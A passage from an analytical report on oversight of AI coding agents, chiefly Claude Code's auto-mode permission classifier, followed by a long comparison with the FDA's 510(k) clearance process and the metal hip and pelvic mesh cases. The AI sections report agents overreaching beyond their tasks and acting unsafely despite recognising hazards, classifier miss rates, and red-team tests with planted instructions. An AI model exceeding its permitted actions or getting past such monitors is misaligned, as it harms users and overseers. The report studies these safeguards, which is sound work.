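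Most of the experiment's limits favour the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach tends to look like sensible problem-solving, and the classifier did worst on that kind of action in March.

The study also planted one command per session and counted only misses, so a labeller that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An outside firm recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and published the comparison.

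People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Their job was easier than that of Anthropic's testers because the session was short, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts contained something to object to.

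For another group, a model handled the routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all 7 overreaching actions, but the participants blocked only 53.9% of them. A correct label is of limited use if the person reviewing the action then approves it. Auto mode avoids this by blocking the action itself.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

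On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. It is now the default on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Unattended runs and organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. Administrators can turn auto mode off. The classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but in March it ran on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

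### Standing rules that grow too broad

Long before auto mode, users could avoid prompts by writing an allow rule, which permanently approves a type of command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules permit almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so the second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first. Both figures appear to be shares of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

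Users can cause category creep themselves. Someone tired of approving the same harmless script allows Python, and the rule then also covers scripts that nobody has written yet. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that always-allow choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts. A long run of approvals also does not show that the user wants a rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

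Yan's study tested rules that people write in advance. Participants in a third group each set four rules, one each for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They blocked about 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups. Some of them were recruited in a later round that was only for this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

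Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on. Allow rules take effect before the classifier runs, so a rule that permits all Python commands would let the most dangerous ones run without the classifier checking them. The suspended rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

Narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's tests to run, still apply. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, even these can let a destructive command through if it matches the rule in a way the user didn't expect. A setting sends every shell command to the classifier, even if a rule allows it, but the setting is off by default because each check takes time and may cost money.

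Permission creep could also return through the list of what the classifier trusts. By default, the list covers only the current project and its linked repositories, but the user can add more, such as the company's servers. After the classifier blocks several actions, Claude Code offers to draft additions based on the project and recent sessions. The user accepts or rejects the draft as a whole and can edit it afterwards. The offer comes when the user is annoyed at being interrupted, which is also when people wrote the broad allow rules. However, the same procedure offers to remove those rules.

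### One company makes the agent and the labeller

Auto mode's labels aren't independent, because Anthropic makes the agent, the classifier and the rules, and benefits when Claude works for longer without stopping. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests.

That interest matters most when Anthropic decides how many misses to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Auto mode's second stage makes the product far more pleasant to use but lets more overreach through. The choice may well be right, since a tool that blocked one harmless call in twelve would lead people to turn off the checks again. Anthropic also published the figures for both stages. But because misses are hard to notice, few users could tell if the company accepted even more of them to make the product more convenient.

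The best defense of auto mode is that the realistic alternative is a tired human reviewer or no reviewer at all. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off. For those users, a classifier that misses 17% of overreach is a large improvement. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reads every command carefully.

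In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. Willison also noted that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

The reply about tired humans doesn't meet that request, because it justifies using a model as the labeller but not letting the model's maker decide how well it works. Anthropic has brought in outsiders for some tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made changes. Those attacks were more malicious than normal use, so neither figure applies to ordinary sessions.

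Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether planted instructions could take over the agent. None of its attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks off, so the classifier had few attacks to block and the test mostly measured the models' own resistance. Anthropic commissioned this evaluation. The Gujarat pollution audits, discussed later in this report, bear on what happens when the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector.

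### Agents that recognise a risk and act anyway

The agent and the classifier are both Claude models, so they may miss the same dangers, which would make the classifier's check less useful than it seems. One might also ask why the agent needs a separate classifier when it can judge the danger itself.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 328 risky situations. The models recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when they read a short summary of the situation, but they acted safely in fewer than 26% of cases when placed in it as agents.

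Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 18.3% of cases by itself, in 55.2% with a safety reminder, and in 79.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed summaries of its proposed actions. A labeller can therefore be useful even if it comes from the same company as the agent, though the two may still share blind spots.

The gap persists in many newer models. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which every page looks harmless and the danger appears only when the agent combines the pages. In one, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40°C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C.

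When the researchers showed models these pages and asked what to do, the models that reasoned before answering said "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. As agents, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and in 81% to 89% of those cases they had said "stop" when shown the same pages.

The closed models in the study, from Anthropic and OpenAI, caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs. Some kept harm low by getting little done, with three of the five set-ups finishing only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 caused no harm and finished 78.4% of the harmless versions.

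*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar divide when six models directed a robot in laboratory and kitchen tasks. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% when the models answered questions in a chat to 47% when they controlled a simulated arm, and the whole rise came from the three models with downloadable weights. In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. Claude Fable 5.2 acted unsafely in 11% to 31% of episodes, depending on the set-up, and had flagged the hazard in all but one of those unsafe episodes. These figures include cases where the model refused at first but gave in when the operator insisted.

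Models seem to act more safely when they consider a risk thoroughly. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), unsafe actions fell most, by 33 to 67 percentage points among leading models, when a model noticed a risk and then explicitly assessed what could happen. This supports the design of the classifier's second stage, which has to reason about an action before clearing it.

But a reviewer also needs the right facts in front of it. Zhou and colleagues stopped one model just before the final click and asked it whether the action should go ahead, which reduced the harm by only 5 to 12 percentage points. The model answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the page it was looking at, and in 2% to 14% when it had read the fact in an earlier email. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the contents of emails or web pages, so it can recognise a danger that depends on them only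 if the user or Claude Code supplies the relevant fact.

### Judging a command by its effects

One way to supply the missing facts is to run the command somewhere safe and see what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system built on this principle. The paper gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes files that the computer can recreate, but in another, where a project file contains different instructions, the same command deletes the source code and its history.

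Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, cuts off the network and runs the command. It then writes a short report of the files the command changed, the passwords or keys it read and the connections it tried to make. A model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, and auto mode blocked 3.9%. The difference in harm was smaller on a more varied set of 682 tasks, at 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode.

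These figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because the researchers used the same models throughout to make the comparison fair, with a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer. The 102 paired tasks also suit Caper, because they contain the kind of harm that a command's text doesn't show.

When the reviewer had only a prediction of what the command would do, harm fell to 3.9%, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it could see the observed effects, it let slightly more harm through and blocked almost none of the twins. A reviewer that can't see what a command does has to either trust it or refuse it, so making the reviewer more cautious prevents more harm only by blocking more harmless commands.

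Showing the effects to the agent itself worked less well. Under another system in the test, the agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and could undo them. It undid them in only 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and harm occurred in 35.3%.

With Caper's report, a typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it, and the cost per task rose slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. But Caper covers only shell commands, and it can't undo anything that leaves the machine. An email or a bank transfer can't be tried out first, so for those actions the reviewer still depends on the text of the call. The report can show that a command would delete three database tables, but a model still has to decide whether the user agreed to that, which is the judgment that auto mode's classifier most often got wrong.

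## US medical device classes and clearance by comparison with older devices

Auto mode's classifier sometimes treated a user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one. US medical device law deliberately allows something similar. A company that wants to sell a new device can usually get permission by showing that the device is enough like one already on the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes the decision, calls this permission a clearance.

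Some devices instead need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, reports 2,895 clearances and 44 approvals in fiscal 2013.

### Three classes and a default

In the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Congress told FDA to sort every existing type of device into one of three classes.

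| Class | What the maker needs before selling | Rules that apply afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Usually nothing | General controls, such as registration, sound manufacturing and injury reports | A tube that delivers oxygen through the nose |
| II | Usually a clearance | General controls plus special controls for that type, such as a performance standard or a patient registry | A dialysis system |
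| III | Premarket approval, typically with a clinical trial and a factory inspection | General controls and often further conditions | A replacement heart valve |

A device's class depends on how dangerous it is, but also on how much experts know about it and how much regulation it takes to control the risk, as Kessler and Phillips (2010) explain in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*. This is why a dialysis system can be in Class II even though it keeps people alive.

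A new device starts in Class III by default, much as the Model Context Protocol treats a tool without hints as destructive. If FDA finds it substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, it takes the predicate's class instead. Section 510(k) of the main US law on food, drugs and devices requires the company to notify FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device, so people in the industry call both the notification and the whole process a "510(k)".

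Congress expected this route to be minor and temporary. It was meant to keep devices already on sale in 1976 from having an advantage over newer competitors while FDA sorted devices into classes. In a report that year, a House committee took a narrow view of equivalence. It treated near-copies of existing devices as equivalent, but wanted devices with different materials, designs or energy sources to go to Class III automatically.

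The plan failed in practice. Sorting devices into classes took 14 years, and FDA issued very few of the performance standards that were supposed to keep Class II devices safe. Premarket approval took too many resources to apply widely, and comparison with older devices became the normal way to market. In 1990 Congress wrote FDA's working definition of substantial equivalence into law, and companies no longer had to trace a predicate back to a device from before 1976.

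About two-thirds of the devices that enter the US market each year need no review, because FDA or Congress has exempted their type. For Class I, FDA lets companies decide whether a device belongs to an exempt type, though it can overrule them. Companies therefore label their own devices, but only within types that FDA has already judged to be low-risk.

### How FDA decides

The company proposes the predicate. It can choose a device from before 1976, one that FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that FDA has already cleared. It can't choose a device that FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be mislabelled or adulterated. A recall by the manufacturer doesn't disqualify a predicate.

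FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) gives the order in which the agency then considers the comparison:

1. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
2. Do they have the same technological characteristics, meaning no significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features? If so, they are equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, the devices are not equivalent.
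4. If the questions are the same, are the company's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

The third step is to check whether the new device could go wrong in a way that the predicate could not. If a company changes the plastic in a catheter, a thin tube that doctors insert into the body, the new plastic might be toxic or might break. So might the old plastic, so the safety questions are the same and tests can answer them. If the company adds a heating element, there is a new question of whether the catheter could burn tissue. Comparing it with the predicate can't answer that, because the predicate had no heating element.

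If FDA finds that the devices are not equivalent, the new one stays in Class III. The company can try again if the only problem was missing data. Otherwise it has to apply for premarket approval or ask FDA to create a new category.

FDA is close to an independent labeller, since a company can't take its application to a more lenient agency. Companies pay fees that fund part of the reviews, but they owe the fees whatever FDA decides. The choice of predicate is less independent, because the company, which wants the lower class, picks the older device against which FDA will judge its product. It can search the public database of cleared devices for the easiest one to match. FDA can reject the choice, but the law doesn't require the company to use the safest or most thoroughly tested predicate.

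### Several predicates, or none

A company may name more than one predicate, for example when its device combines features of two devices with the same intended use, or when it wants to sell one device for several purposes. It can also cite a "reference device", which isn't a predicate but can support part of the evidence, such as a test method, once FDA has decided that the new device raises no different questions.

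Combining features from two predicates can create a problem that neither predicate reveals. For example, a company might put the slippery new coating from one cleared catheter on the unusually flexible core of another. Each predicate supports one feature, but neither shows whether the coating cracks when the core bends. FDA can ask for a test of the combination, but only if a reviewer thinks of the problem. Combining agent tools can create the same kind of problem.

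A company can make a De Novo request for a new device that has no suitable predicate but poses too little risk to justify premarket approval. The request asks FDA to create a new device type in Class I or II. FDA weighs the device's probable benefits against its risks and decides which controls the new type needs. It declines the request if a suitable predicate exists or if no set of controls would be enough.

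A De Novo decision is based on a close review of a particular device, unlike most of the original classifications. Shapiro notes that the expert panels behind those classifications generally considered whole types of device without examining specific products in detail.

The first device in a new De Novo type becomes a predicate for those that follow, so its maker bears most of the burden of showing that the type is safe enough for Class II. In June 2026, FDA published an order placing in Class II a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*, the classification had applied since February 2023, and makers of similar software can now use the simpler 510(k) route. FDA had created 47 device types through De Novo by May 2014. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the device centre's announcements,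 lists more than 30 notices classifying particular device types between June and September 2026, though some, like the imaging software order, may record decisions made years earlier.

### What a comparison can prove

A finding of equivalence means that the new device is about as safe as its predicate, so the new device's safety is unknown if the predicate's is. FDA had not reviewed the devices on sale in 1976 before they reached the market. If one of them injured 5 patients in 100 and nobody had counted the injuries, a new device with the same injury rate could pass the comparison without any error by FDA.

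Long use can make up for missing tests, but only if someone follows the patients. Injury reports don't give a rate unless the number of people with the device is also known, and many injuries go unreported.

Shapiro answers that the assurance comes from the class as well as from the predicate. When FDA places a type of device in Class I or II, it decides that the class's controls are enough to make that type reasonably safe. A clearance then confirms that the new device belongs to the type. This works if the original classification was careful and the controls exist. Shapiro's own history gives reason to doubt both, since the panels rarely studied individual devices and FDA seldom wrote the standards.

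Three expert panels recommended putting surgical mesh in Class II with performance standards. Kessler and Phillips report that by 2010 the FDA had cleared 547 mesh devices but had not made it a priority to write standards or other special controls for them.

Testing a predicate well has only a limited effect on later devices, because the devices cleared by comparison with it become predicates themselves. Kessler and Phillips describe how each clearance added to the devices available for comparison and widened their range of uses and technologies. Companies soon learned that the FDA was more likely to clear a device if they compared it with a recent, similar one. By 2010, comparisons with devices from before 1976 had become unusual.

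Each device in such a chain can be similar to the one before it without being similar to the first. The table shows the failure rates if the original device fails in 1% of patients and each new version fails 10% more often than the previous version, which it uses as its predicate.

| Clearances after the original | Failure rate | Increase over its own predicate | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
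| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

The law requires each device to be as safe as its predicate, so FDA should refuse every one of these slightly less safe devices, but it would first have to detect the difference. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), a trial would need about 163,000 patients per group to distinguish a failure rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1%. Distinguishing the original from the tenth version would take only about 1,100 per group. The 510(k) process doesn't call for that second comparison, though it would reveal the problem and is far easier to carry out.

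Real devices don't get steadily worse, and many new versions are safer than the old ones. The example holds as long as the changes make devices worse on average, by too little for anyone to notice at each step. Small changes can also add up in a device's design without affecting its failure rate, until the tenth version has a different material, shape and method of insertion from the original and the early safety record is no longer good evidence about it.

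### Changes after clearance

When a company changes a device it already sells, FDA's rules require a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the intended use. The company decides whether the change meets that threshold. If it decides that the change does not, it records its reasons in its own files and makes the change. FDA may not see those reasons until it inspects the company or something goes wrong.

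The company knows the change better than anyone, but because a new submission costs money and delays the launch, it has an interest in finding that "could significantly affect" doesn't apply. Changes also matter because, as FDA's 2023 draft points out, a new material or manufacturing process can have effects that no review before sale would catch.

The rule has one protection against gradual drift. FDA tells companies to compare a changed device with the version the agency last cleared, so small changes made since then count together. But once FDA clears the changed device, it becomes the new starting point for comparison.

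Software makes the question more pressing because developers can change it every week. The maker of an AI program that reads scans may want to retrain it whenever new data arrive. Since December 2022, the law has let FDA approve a plan for such changes, called a predetermined change control plan, together with the device. For AI-enabled devices, the plan lists the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If a later change stays within the plan, the maker can release it without a new 510(k).

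A plan for a program that measures the heart on ultrasound images might allow retraining on images from additional scanners. It could require the maker to test each new version on a fixed set of patients and withhold any version whose errors exceed a stated limit. The plan wouldn't allow the maker to start using the program to detect tumours.

Such a plan lets FDA judge a change before it is made, when the agency can still object to the test or the limit. The maker still judges whether a particular change fits the plan, but it now has written criteria and a number to meet instead of a phrase like "significantly affect". To guard against chaining, Congress also requires any other company that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version FDA cleared, before any of the planned changes.

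Fixed criteria work only for changes the maker can foresee. The maker can't plan tests for a use nobody has thought of, so unforeseen changes are left to the ordinary rule and the maker's own judgement.

### The dispute over 510(k)

FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, to review the 510(k) process and suggest improvements. In 2011 the institute concluded that a comparison with existing devices cannot ensure that new ones are safe and effective, and that the government should replace the process.

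Shapiro, a lawyer in private practice in Washington, rejects this, partly on practical grounds. FDA uses 6,376 product codes to distinguish types of device, and no single kind of review suits both contact lenses and pacemakers. FDA could not keep up if thousands of moderate-risk devices a year had to go through premarket approval. Kessler and Phillips also stress that the agency has never had the resources to meet everyone's expectations.

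Defenders of 510(k) also argue on legal grounds that it requires more than resemblance to an older device. Devices in all three classes have to meet the same standard, a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", but FDA accepts different kinds of evidence for each class. Under the 1990 law, the agency can demand laboratory or clinical data whenever a difference in technology calls for them. A maker has to provide more evidence the further its device departs from the predicate.

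FDA's power to ask for data is a good reply to the claim that it merely compares descriptions. The power is less effective against small changes that add up over a chain of devices, because the data FDA asks for concern the difference between a device and its predicate, and each of those differences can be small. Its effect also depends on how readily reviewers use it. Kessler and Phillips, who on the whole defend the programme, say that substantial equivalence, intended use and predicate are vague concepts that leave it open to inconsistent decisions.

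In 1976 every device type on the market went into Class III until FDA could classify it, and meanwhile makers could sell new versions through 510(k). About two dozen of these types, including an artificial hip joint, were still waiting to be classified in 2014. Shapiro sets them aside as a transitional problem that has no bearing on how well 510(k) suits Class I and II. That is fair as a point of law, but the transition had by then lasted 38 years, and the argument that classification supplies the assurance does not apply to types FDA had not yet classified.

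The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about the alternative. The institute asked whether comparison can ensure safety, and comparison alone plainly can't when a device descends from untested ones. Shapiro asked whether a better system is affordable for devices of moderate risk. One alternative is to test each device against fixed requirements. Kessler and Phillips describe the European rules of the time, under which every product had to meet a set of "essential principles" regardless of what was already on the market. FDA later planned a similar, optional 510(k) route, and Citeline's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future?* reported that Jeffrey Shuren, the head of FDA's device centre, expected many companies to prefer it. Fixed requirements would prevent drift, because the tenth version of a device would have to pass the same test as the first. However, somebody has to write them for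 each type of device, which FDA failed to do after 1976. FDA opened the optional route in 2019 for only a limited list of well-understood devices.

### Predicate choice and exemptions since 2018

In 2018 the FDA proposed to steer companies away from old predicates, perhaps by publishing a list of cleared devices whose predicates were more than ten years old. After reading public comments, it concluded that age was a poor guide to choosing a predicate. An older implant may have years of patient data, while a newer predicate is usually better for software because it is more likely to have modern security features.

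The 2023 draft therefore recommends choosing a predicate that FDA cleared based on well-established test methods, that has performed as expected since, and that has no unresolved safety problems from its design or use and no design-related recalls. For example, if many users of an infusion pump have reported battery failures that caused serious injuries, the next company should choose a different pump. If no better predicate exists, the company should explain how its own device avoids the problem. FDA also asks companies to describe their choice in the public summary of the application.

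The draft only makes recommendations. It doesn't change the legal test or the list of valid predicates, so a company can still use as a predicate a device that its maker has recalled for a design fault. Publicity might discourage this, but the draft has not taken effect. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it as "under construction", outside the two groups of documents that the agency prioritised for the year from October 2025. Two companion drafts, on when a 510(k) needs clinical data and on the evidence for implants, have the same status. Their delay matters at least as much as the delay to the advice on predicates, because Shapiro's defence relies on FDA's power to demand data.

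Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life and a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

In June 2026 the agency also stopped requiring 510(k) submissions for thirteen product codes of simple devices that it had never formally classified, according to Knobbe Martens' *FDA to drop 510k requirements for certain low risk devices*. The agency refused a much larger exemption that the Australian company Harrison.ai had requested for four types of AI radiology software, which detect or diagnose suspicious findings, analyse images or alert doctors to urgent cases. The exemption would have let a manufacturer with one cleared product of this kind launch similar ones without a 510(k), as long as it monitored them after release.

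Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes why FDA refused the exemption in April 2026. Under the exemption, the manufacturer would have assessed the risk of its own device and decided whether its monitoring plan was proportionate, and FDA would have had no way to evaluate the plan. The petition also argued that radiologists would notice if the software went wrong, because they see the same images. FDA replied that radiologists often can't tell at that point whether the software is right. With a suspicious mammogram, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out.

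FDA also denied that one clearance is evidence about a company's next product, since the company might follow different methods or lack the skills for a different task. It looked at all the devices it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software, and found that it had put every application on hold at some point. In each case, this was partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies already sold a similar product. The holds support Shapiro's claim that reviewers ask for more than a resemblance, and they suggest how much the exemption would have let through unchecked.

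FDA recommended change control plans as a way to get some of what the petition wanted. It made the refusal final in September (康, 2026, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*). Makers of this software still have to judge whether each change is big enough to need a new submission.

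## Hip implants and pelvic mesh: long chains of comparison and late reclassification

The DePuy ASR XL artificial hip and the meshes that surgeons implanted through the vagina reached US patients through long chains of comparison with older devices, and both injured patients. In each case, more than seven years passed between the first public warning and FDA's order that makers prove such devices safe and effective.

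The two cases went wrong in different ways. Metal hips of this kind were always in the highest risk class, but FDA kept clearing them as if they were in a lower one. Pelvic mesh was classed as moderate risk by comparison with a product for repairing hernias.

### The ancestors of the ASR XL

To replace a hip, a surgeon fixes a cup in the pelvis and a ball, called the femoral head, on a stem in the thigh bone. In a metal-on-metal hip, the surfaces of the cup and ball that rub together are both metal. Makers hoped this design would last longer in young, active patients than other common implants, in which at least one of those surfaces is plastic or ceramic.

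FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) searched FDA's database and documents from its Freedom of Information office for the device's predicates, then for the predicates of those predicates. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, among them 52 cups and 15 heads and sleeves.

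Innolitics' *K080991*, a copy of the clearance record, describes the last device in the chain as an extension of ASR systems that FDA had already cleared. Its cups were 64 to 70 millimetres across and its heads 57 to 63 millimetres, and DePuy supplied no clinical data.

The comparison used three features: the surface, the metal-on-metal joint and the head size, which was similar to that of earlier heads but larger. Each feature resembled something in an older device, but no older device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate", according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

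The larger head may have raised the risk of failure. FDA's proposal on these hips (Federal Register, 2013) cites a British study in which metal-on-metal hips with larger heads failed more often within five years. Makers later sent FDA analyses of more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* lists larger heads, and cups that cover less of the head, among the features that may be associated with heavier wear. Failed hips aren't a fair sample of all hips, so these analyses can't show how much risk a larger head adds.

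The failed hips also wore more than laboratory tests had predicted before clearance. According to FDA's 2013 proposal, such tests can underestimate wear by a factor of ten. This weakens Shapiro's argument that FDA can protect patients by demanding data whenever a new device differs from its predicate, because a wear test is of little use if it doesn't reproduce what happens in a patient.

The chain led back to three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed a second operation to replace the implant far more often than patients with other hips. The three still counted as valid predicates, the older devices to which new ones are compared, because neither FDA nor a court had removed them from the market. Shuren told Bloomberg News in 2012 that the law obliged FDA to accept such predicates.

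The failure of an old design doesn't prove that a modern version will fail, since materials and manufacturing may have improved. But if the two differ that much, the old design isn't evidence that the modern one is safe either.

### How the problem came to light

The Australian joint registry reported a high rate of revision surgery for the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the US clearance. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009 and gave "declining demand" as the reason. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed a revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy then recalled the device worldwide, after surgeons had implanted an estimated 93,000 ASR hips.

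Ardaugh and colleagues think that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, because the difference was visible in the Australian data after nine months. A sample-size calculation supports this. By the statistical standards used earlier for the chain of devices each slightly worse than the last, a trial would need only about 120 patients per group to distinguish a 13% revision rate from one of 3.25%. However, those are five-year rates, so the trial would have taken a long time.

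### A high-risk class without the high-risk review

An expert panel suggested in 1982 that a performance standard would make metal-on-metal hips safe enough. FDA disagreed because it thought too little was known about them, and in 1987 it put them in Class III.

Because metal-on-metal hips were already on sale in 1976, makers could keep using 510(k) until FDA issued a separate order requiring approval applications. Congress told the agency in 1990 to set a schedule for these orders. The order for metal-on-metal hips came in February 2016, so the hips were labeled high risk for 28 years without the review that label normally requires.

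Many other devices were in the same position. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier studies, gives figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. From 2003 to 2007, FDA cleared 228 of 342 submissions for Class III devices through 510(k) and approved 78% of 217 original applications for premarket approval, or about 169. FDA therefore let more Class III devices onto the market through the 510(k) exception than through premarket approval, the standard route. In December 2012, 19 types of Class III device could still use 510(k).

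### From hernia mesh to the pelvic floor

Pelvic organ prolapse happens when weakened tissue lets the bladder, uterus or bowel drop against the wall of the vagina. Surgeons can repair it with the patient's own tissue, but the prolapse often returns. Many surgeons therefore began to reinforce the repair with synthetic mesh inserted through the vagina.

The idea of treating prolapse with mesh came from hernia surgery. Surgeons thought of prolapse as a kind of hernia, according to *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants*, and mesh worked well for hernias. The success of narrow mesh slings against urinary incontinence also encouraged surgeons.

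The chain of clearances began with Mersilene, a polyester mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954. In 1996 FDA cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen, a sling for incontinence, with Mersilene as its predicate. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out that nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. In its 1999 guidance for new meshes, FDA asked for tests of the force needed to tear or burst the material, but not of how it held up under repeated strain. In 2001 the agency cleared the first mesh designed specifically for prolapse.

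Mesh moved from use in the abdominal wall to the urethra and then the vagina, and kept its moderate-risk classification at each step. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* calls this kind of drift "predicate creep", which is a form of category creep.

ProteGen was sold only briefly and left the market in the late 1990s. According to *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*, this followed a rise in complications, including mesh that eroded into the vagina. The devices that FDA had cleared by comparison with ProteGen stayed on sale, and companies kept adding new ones to the chain.

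*Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) searched FDA's records for every clearance that cited Mersilene or ProteGen, then for clearances that cited those devices in turn. None of the submissions for the 61 devices it found contained clinical trial evidence. The paper also searched a large review of prolapse surgery for the first randomised trial of each mesh. For the 29 products it could match to a clearance, the first trial came between 1 and 14 years after clearance, with a median of 5. Johnson & Johnson had sold one of these products, Gynecare Prolift, for three years before FDA cleared it.

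A device can be safe even if it descends from one that was withdrawn. One of ProteGen's descendants, a tension-free tape for incontinence cleared in 1998, belongs to a type of sling that Heneghan and colleagues describe as safe and effective on the evidence so far. But comparison with an earlier device couldn't distinguish the good descendants from the bad ones.

### What happened when FDA asked for studies

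Starting in January 2012, the FDA ordered makers of pelvic mesh to study their products in patients. In March 2017, Heneghan and colleagues checked all 119 orders issued in 2012.

| Response to the order | Orders |
|---|---|
| The maker stopped selling the device | 79 |
| The maker changed the stated use, so the order no longer applied | 26 |
| The maker was carrying out a study | 11 |
| The maker had gone out of business | 2 |
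| The device wasn't a vaginal mesh | 1 |

Because some makers combined their orders, the 11 came to only seven studies, with 2,756 participants. None had reported results after five years.

Two-thirds of the orders ended with a product leaving the market. This may have protected future patients, but women who already had the mesh in their bodies never learned how risky it was. The withdrawals also don't prove that makers expected bad results, since a study may have cost more than the product earned.

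The 26 changes of use are more worrying for anyone designing a labelling system. FDA's demand depended on what the maker said the mesh was for. The maker could end the demand by deleting prolapse from the list of uses, without changing the mesh, and a surgeon could still use it for prolapse.

### Family trees of devices

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces mesh in the opposite direction. It starts with the 77 meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and follows each one's predicates back as far as the agency's website allowed. The study covers meshes for all purposes, most of them unrelated to prolapse.

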